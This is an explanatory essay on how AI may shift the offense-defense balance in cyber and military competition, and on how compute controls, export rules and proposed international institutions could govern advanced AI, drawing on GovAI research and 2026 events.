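Missile defence probably fails the second condition. In a standard model, each interceptor hits its missile with probability P, and each missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship with probability Q. If the attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If P is 0.5, Q is 0.8 and the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, 10 missiles produce 4 hits and 100 produce 40. Increasing missiles and interceptors in proportion always helps the attacker. The defender could avoid this only by firing a virtual wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way and endanger friendly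 forces.

A large enough swarm of defensive drones might fill the airspace around a target, because drones can coordinate closely, hover in one place and take on several attackers in turn. Growing investment by both sides would then favor the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern called OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain, and it depends on the defenders relying on drones rather than guns or some other weapon.

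In a companion article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe explain why they concentrate on quantity. New kinds of weapon require new tactics, which armies learn partly by trial and error, so their effects are hard to foresee. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence. The effects of having more of an existing weapon are easier to predict. AI could increase the number of drones in a swarm or the number of flaws a searcher finds. But Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that its greatest effect might come from a new capability nobody has foreseen.

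### Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them

The cyber model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds as much as the last. In an appendix, Garfinkel and Dafoe vary these assumptions and report that reasonable changes leave the basic mechanism intact. The turning point can move a long way, however. If searchers keep coming across flaws they already know, the number still to find shrinks exponentially with effort. Equal efforts of 10 would then leave the attacker with 2.3 zero days instead of none, and equal efforts of 30 would still leave 0.5.

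Correlated discoveries help the defender, since a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero day. The paper's appendix confirms this and suggests that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do. A 2026 post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, collected in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "patching"*, offers weak evidence for this. It reports that the company Aisle used smaller, cheaper models to reproduce results that Anthropic had published for its Mythos model. The evidence is weak because a flaw is easier to find once someone has published it.

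CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes software whose flaws eventually run out from software in which testers keep finding more. If the flaws run out, faster testing helps the defender, who may even find them all before release. Otherwise, it may only uncover more flaws for attackers to use and defenders to repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe similarly expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI can speed up the search for flaws, but it also helps people write more software, which adds new ones.

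The weakest assumption seems to be an unstated one, that a flaw stops being useful as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose defenders repair only a share q of the flaws they find before an attack. If both sides make the same effort x, up to 10, the attacker has x × (10 − qx)/10 usable flaws. When q is 0.6, this number peaks at about 4.2 when x is just over 8, and is still 4 when both sides have found every flaw. When q is 0.5 or less, the number never falls, and OD-scaling disappears.

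Recent evidence suggests that repair is the bottleneck. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* (2026) charts figures from Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for finding software flaws, which fall from 23,019 finds to 88 published advisories. Another 1,006 flaws were still waiting for a patch, and reviewing the finds took security firms a huge amount of work. The figures are not enough to calculate q, because some finds may be mistaken or still under review, but they show how far discovery can outpace repair. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), an essay on the LessWrong forum, argues similarly, in terms close to the model's, that AI is moving discovery from sparse to dense sampling. The essay says this should eventually favour defence, but that slow patching is likely to make 2026 and 2027 a bumpy transition.

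The mathematical paper behind *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* suggests that deploying patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of either patches or attacks. Provos (2026), in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, doubts that patching can ever keep up and proposes designing software so that whole classes of flaws no longer matter. In the model, this would reduce N, the number of flaws. With 5 flaws instead of 10, each as easy to find as before, each side would still find half of them with an effort of 5, and the attacker would expect 1.25 zero days instead of 2.5.

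Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) is more pessimistic about defence in general, because an attacker needs only one working path while a defender has to account for all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe's fourth condition already allows for this asymmetry, so it rules out OD-scaling only if the number of paths grows faster than anyone can cover them. Paths that require several steps also give the defender several chances to stop the attack. If there are 100 independent three-step paths and each step works 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a breach is about 9.5 per cent. Halving each step's success rate reduces it to about 1.2 per cent.

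For many organisations, only the attacker's investment grows. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) distinguishes leading companies such as Google, which has used AI to catch a flaw in widely used database software before its release, from "trailing-edge" organisations that run old software and have few security staff. It cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such neglect may have been a reasonable risk when skilled attackers were too scarce to pursue most targets, but AI makes each attack cheaper and removes much of that protection. In the model, if the defender's effort stays at 2 while the attacker's rises from 2 to 10, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to gain rises from 1.6 to 8.

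Murphy and Stone expect many organisations to invest more only after suffering serious damage. Some may instead rely on large suppliers, whose security already partly covers their customers. That would protect these organisations better, but it would also give a few technology companies another advantage of scale.

### What a two-to-one lead is worth

Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling results hold the ratio between the two sides' investments fixed. A state that pulls ahead in AI changes that ratio, and the size of its advantage then depends on how far both sides have already scaled up. Suppose two states run separate software with 10 flaws each, and each can apply its full effort both to its own software and to its rival's. The leader always has twice the follower's effort.

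| Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Zero days the leader has against the follower | Zero days the follower has against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The lead is most valuable when the leader has just secured its own systems and the follower is only halfway there. Its value then falls to nothing, even though the ratio stays the same. A state in the fourth row would have a reason to act before its advantage ran out, and its rival would have reason to fear this. If defence eventually wins, dominance in this domain would be temporary unless the leader used its lead to gain something more lasting.

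In practice, rivals run much of the same software, so a leader that publishes a fix for a flaw also protects its rival, while one that keeps the flaw secret for later use leaves its own systems exposed. A stock of zero days also falls far short of controlling another country. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of striking first, which earlier scholars treated separately. Dafoe's agenda associates a decisive strategic advantage with both easy attack and a benefit from moving first, so the models cover only one of the two conditions.

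### Are states worse off when attack is easy?

Most scholars have assumed that states are worse off when attack is easier, because easy attack worsens the security dilemma and makes war more tempting. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that the relationship between offensive advantage and states' welfare is U-shaped. States do best when defence has a strong advantage, worst when neither side has one, and somewhere in between when offence has a strong advantage.

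In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. An attacker with arms a beats a defender with arms d with probability ma/(ma + d), where m is the offensive advantage. When forces are equal, the attacker wins half the time at m = 1 and 90 per cent of the time at m = 9. While peace lasts, a higher m makes states worse off because each has to spend more to deter the other. If m goes high enough, no affordable level of arms will deter an attack, and war follows.

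But once war is unavoidable and attack has the advantage, further increases in m make the war less costly. Who attacks matters more than who has the larger army, so extra arms add less to a side's chance of winning. Between equal forces, increasing one side's arms by 1 per cent raises that chance by about 0.25 percentage points at m = 1, but only 0.09 at m = 9. Wars are also shorter. Each operation ends in stalemate with probability 1/(m + 1), so a war takes two operations on average at m = 1 and 1.1 at m = 9. The winner then absorbs the loser and no longer needs to arm against it. The authors compare this with the unification of Japan around 1600, after siege cannon and professional armies had made castles easier to take, and with the Qin conquest of China in 230–221 BC.

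This is the closest that Dafoe's work on the balance comes to a case for one power absorbing its rivals, but the authors say it does not imply that conquering the whole world would improve welfare. Oceans and mountains still favour defenders, and a bad regime would be harder to remove once it had consolidated power. They also prefer voluntary federation, which avoids the losses of war. "Welfare" here means the combined payoffs of the two states, and the model leaves out how the winner treats the people it has conquered.

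Nuclear weapons limit the argument further, because neither state attacks if even a certain victory would cost more than it gained, however large m is. The authors call this the Pyrrhic victory condition. It holds when the cost of war exceeds the discounted value of ruling the rival's territory plus half the value of the disputed issues. If the territory is worth 0.5 of a state's resources, the issues are worth 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the threshold is 0.65. The authors suggest that the condition may hold for much of the world today, because of nuclear arsenals and nuclear states' guarantees to their allies. If so, AI that made attack easier would not lead to conquest unless it also made retaliation ineffective, for example through much better missile defence.

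Scholars still disagree about whether the offense-defense balance predicts war. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera 1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon 1997) argues that offensive advantage on land might instead deter cautious leaders, because it makes the outcome of a war more variable. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) argues that the balance affects the likelihood and severity of war by making deterrence easier or harder, but Blagden doubts that defensive advantage offers states a way out of the security dilemma. Garfinkel and Dafoe decline to take a side. Leaders often misjudge the balance, which makes its effect on war harder to test. Bressler and colleagues list six invasions, from Japan's attack on Korea in 1592 to Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980, whose planners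 expected a quick victory but faced years of attrition.

The balance is also hard to measure. Maxwell Tabarrok has argued that it rarely changes, because the rate of deaths from conflict shows no long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. That may be right, since in Bressler and colleagues' model a large shift towards offence can make wars both more likely and less deadly. For cyber conflict, Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that uses data from existing industry reports to track trends in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. The framework could show whether defenders as a whole are gaining ground, but not how close they are to the turning point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

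That would require an estimate of N, the total number of flaws, including those nobody has found. A defender can estimate N by comparing independent searches. If two teams each find 20 flaws and 4 are the same, each team has found about a fifth of the total, which suggests there are about 100. But if the teams use similar AI tools, they will find more of the same flaws. With 10 in common, the estimate would fall to 40, and a defender who believed it could stop searching much too early.

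## Control of computing power and international institutions

AI is trained and run on compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Compute increasingly determines how much effort attackers and defenders can put into finding flaws. A government that controls it can limit what AI others build and how heavily they use it. GovAI researchers turned to compute because its owner can withhold it, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

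*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make computing power easier to govern. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to serve particular customers. Regulators can measure how much computing power someone has. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps in chipmaking, so rules for those companies affect everyone who buys from them. The paper's 19 authors, who came from GovAI, OpenAI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere, disagree about which of the policies they describe would be desirable.

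Governments could use compute to see what developers are doing, for example by making cloud companies report large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could change who gets compute by giving more to beneficial projects or poorer countries, or by pooling it in a joint international project. They could also enforce rules through the hardware, with physical limits on how many chips a developer can link together or a mechanism for disabling chips remotely.

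Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and concentrate power. A remote off switch, which would let whoever controls it shut down a rival, is much more dangerous than a register of who owns which chips. One measure they list would divide this power by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. If five governments held keys and any three could approve a run, no government could start or block one alone. If all five had to agree, each could block anyone else's run.

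The authors also propose limits on compute controls. Regulators would leave small-scale computing alone, use technology that protects privacy, and regularly review which chips still need controls. They would use compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. These limits would help only if a court or some other independent body could enforce them against the regulator.

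Some dangerous systems may need so little compute that such controls would miss them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Training it took about a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used that same year to train its language model GPT-3, yet similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

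### Falling costs help followers and leaders

Controls on compute also weaken as training gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues, including Heim, who was then at GovAI, use "compute efficiency" to mean how much performance a developer gets for a given investment in training. They write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money invested, f_h converts money into computation and f_a converts computation into performance.

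The amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a given level of performance nearly thirteenfold every two years.

The improvement has an "access effect", because a given level of performance costs less, and a "performance effect", because a given budget buys more performance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose costs fall tenfold every two years while three developers keep their budgets constant. The table measures each developer's best model by what it would have cost to train in year 0.

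| Year | Budget of $1 billion | Budget of $100 million | Budget of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | $100 billion | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 6 | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion |

If a capability costs $1 billion in year 0, the second developer can afford it after two years and the third after six. By then, the leader can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion in year 0. All three developers have the original capability, but the leader still has ten times the second developer's computing power and a thousand times the third's.

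In reality, leading developers have also increased their budgets. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every two years, it would be spending $8 billion by year 6, and its lead over the second developer would have grown from two years to nearly four.

A leader loses this advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to gain from a larger budget. But Pilz and colleagues note that a leader may have locked in its customers by then. A slight lead can also stay valuable when the goal is to beat an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. Military competition is plausibly similar, so a ceiling might do less to equalise power between states than between companies.

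The same model has a more hopeful implication for safety. If the largest developers usually reach dangerous capabilities first, governments that oversee them can get some warning before many others can train similar models. How useful the warning is depends on the balance between attack and defence, and on how long others take to catch up.

### Copying and renting in 2026

The cost of using AI has recently fallen much faster than training costs do in the example. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. These figures are for running a model, so they are little direct evidence of who can train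 one. If training costs fell equally fast, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be 11 months behind instead of two years, but would still have only a tenth of the compute.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also shortens the delay. Pilz and colleagues initially assume that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves, at full cost. If distillation cut the cost of reproducing a capability by 90%, the $100 million developer could match the leader's model as soon as it went on sale, and the $1 million developer would need four years instead of six. Distillation therefore has a strong access effect, but it does little to help a follower overtake the leader. A leader can also block it by keeping its best model private.

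In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), cited an American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

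Chinese laboratories had also found a way around export controls by using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (described by the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to chips in overseas data centres.

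In the invented example, losing half its compute sets a developer back about seven months. If costs fell 13-fold a year, the setback would be only about three months. Chip controls therefore delay a developer less when efficiency improves quickly. They can still preserve a lead, because the restricted developer stays behind until it gets more chips or a better method than the leader has.

The location of data centres affects which government can impose such controls. In 2025 GovAI estimated that building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would cost about the same in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The estimates are provisional, since nobody had yet built one that large in the Emirates, and they leave out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection. If they are roughly right, American companies are going to the Emirates for reasons other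 than inherently lower costs, and the US government could keep more of these data centres at home without adding much to their cost.

GovAI also studied how governance might change with inference scaling, which means using more compute each time a model runs. Rules based only on training compute could fail to cover a model that becomes dangerous when it has longer to reason. But inference scaling gives more power to whoever controls the data centres.

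### Four kinds of international authority

The United States can refuse a chip licence on its own, but rivals who agree to restrain themselves need some way to tell whether the others are complying. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe describes four possible institutions, in order of increasing power:

- A safety agency would set and administer international standards.
- A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would also check compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions.
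- A stronger institution would be able to enforce cooperation itself.
- An authority modelled on a 1946 plan for atomic energy would control the dangerous technology directly. It would have a monopoly on strategic AI and be sufficiently independent of the great powers.

Dafoe considers the safety agency feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing, partly because states cannot tell who is complying until they agree on what compliance means. The atomic model would end a race by creating an extreme concentration of power. He says it would need especially careful design to reassure powerful states and ensure that the people in charge were competent and well motivated.

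He points to safeguards against abuse that countries already use, including elections, free expression, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. These depend on people being able to resist a government that ignores them. It is unclear who could resist a world authority that alone controlled the most powerful AI.

Dafoe also conjectures that, to cooperate, states need to see large gains from an agreement or large risks without one, and that it helps if they already trust each other. They should broadly agree on its terms and be able to check compliance easily, publicly and quickly. Cheating should bring little benefit and do little harm to the other side, which is more likely if the technology favours defence or takes a long time to produce a decisive advantage.

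Dafoe thought it would be harder in AI than in other fields to agree on terms, check compliance, and limit both the temptation to cheat and the harm from cheating. He was more hopeful that fear of an unrestricted race would make the gains from cooperation obvious. He also wrote in 2018 that relations between China and the West were relatively cooperative compared with those between rivals in other arms races. That seems much less true after years of chip controls and the recent accusations over distillation.

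### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The atomic model comes from a report that a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. The committee's consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own all the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run every activity with military uses. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a GovAI working paper, examines how a version of this plan became American policy and why it failed.

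The consultants wanted to spread the authority's reactors and other facilities across several countries, so that no single government could seize them all if the authority collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto over atomic matters. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States gave up little in the early stages. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal its only two bargaining assets, its uranium and thorium resources and the secrecy of its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to continue.

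The Soviet Union proposed instead that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. It wanted to keep the veto and leave punishment to each country's own laws. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, found this unacceptable. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as an effective veto.

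Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials believed their monopoly would last for years. In 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

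A more basic obstacle was the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans there was no secret bomb programme would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack. Suppose the United States needed to inspect at least 80 per cent of possible sites, but the Soviet Union considered anything above 30 per cent too dangerous. No amount of inspection would then satisfy both. An agreement would require a way to check compliance that revealed less about everything else.

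Similarly, an inspector can count the chips in an AI data centre without knowing whether they are being used to design medicines or weapons. The privacy-preserving monitoring that Sastry and colleagues discuss might reveal this without exposing a company's or a state's secrets. If both sides trusted the method, it could allow an agreement that ordinary inspections would not.

Zaidi and Dafoe list seven contrasts between AI and nuclear technology, most of which suggest that AI will be harder to control. They point out that AI is more widespread and less secret, that it has no obvious strategic plateau, and that private companies lead its development. Its accident risks are subtler, and probably harder to manage because AI systems adapt. Compliance is also harder to verify for AI than for nuclear technology, because countries can observe one another's nuclear tests and missile deployments without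 permission.

Governments in 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and seen two cities destroyed, which made radical proposals easier to take seriously. States might not get such a clear warning about AI before they need to act. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less completely opposed.

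### Who would govern the governors?

Two proposals from 2023 are meant to provide some of the benefits of international control without a single atomic authority. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four institutions. Dafoe co-wrote it, but he, Ho and Barnhart were at Google DeepMind. Robert Trager, who also worked at Oxford, was the only author affiliated with GovAI.

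Their Commission on Frontier AI would assess the opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Its power would come from deciding what counts as the scientific consensus. To prevent governments from shaping that consensus to suit themselves, the authors want a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, and broad geographic representation. They acknowledge that broad representation could make useful agreement harder.

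An AI Safety Project would bring together researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models. It would have little power over AI companies and might struggle to get enough access to their models. It could also slow safety work inside the companies by taking their researchers.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would have more authority. It would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance, through methods ranging from countries' own reports to inspections of data centres. A small group of leading states could act quickly but might then have trouble persuading other states to join. Ho and colleagues leave open which procedures would make the organisation both effective and legitimate, so they do not settle who could overrule it.

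The Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and share access to them among its members. The authors suggest that a neutral coalition with strong technology might reduce the power of competing states and make it less dangerous for any of them to fall behind. But the Collaborative would itself have considerable power, and sharing its systems widely could also spread dangerous capabilities. The authors call for a clear mandate and strict security, which protect better against leaks than against abuse by the people in charge.

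Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, rely on access to markets instead. Trager and Heim were affiliated with GovAI, and other authors came from universities, Microsoft and research institutes. GovAI also published a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, with a note that its blog posts represent their authors' views rather than the organisation's.

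"International Governance of Civilian AI" proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose regulation meets minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. If it ignored a violation, it would then risk losing access to the other members' markets.

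For example, suppose weak regulation saves a country's companies $5 billion a year, and they earn a 20 per cent profit, or $8 billion, on $40 billion of AI-related exports. If the participating states buy half of these exports, a ban costs the companies $4 billion in profit, which is less than weak regulation saves them. The ban costs them more than they save only if participants buy more than 62.5 per cent of the exports. Countries with large markets would therefore hold much of the power, whatever the organisation's formal rules.

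The main protection against abuse is a mixed board. Trager and colleagues want seats for states with leading AI companies, for other states, and for technical experts and civil society. National regulators would deal directly with companies, which would make it harder for a foreign government to use inspections to steal technology. The board could still face pressure to withhold a certificate for political reasons, and Trager and colleagues say its decision-making rules should guard against this.

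The proposal's greatest limitation is that it covers only civilian AI. The authors focus on civilian AI because private companies do most of the leading work and military agreements would take longer. Their definition of civilian AI excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could escape the rules by moving its most powerful systems into a military national project, where concentrated power may be most dangerous.

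### What exists by late 2026

The scientific commission is the proposal closest to being carried out. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose reports would inform policy without prescribing it. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also brings together experts nominated by many governments. National institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute do some of the work that Ho and colleagues had in mind for a safety project, but there is no single large international laboratory for it.

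Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for their system, with agreement on its structure within six months. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, but three years later no international organisation appears to certify countries' AI regulation or hold leading models on behalf of a broad coalition.

Individual governments and the European Union already hold some of the enforcement powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The United States decides who may buy advanced American chips and, since November, which data centres may use them to serve Chinese companies. A Chinese company that loses access has no international board to appeal to.
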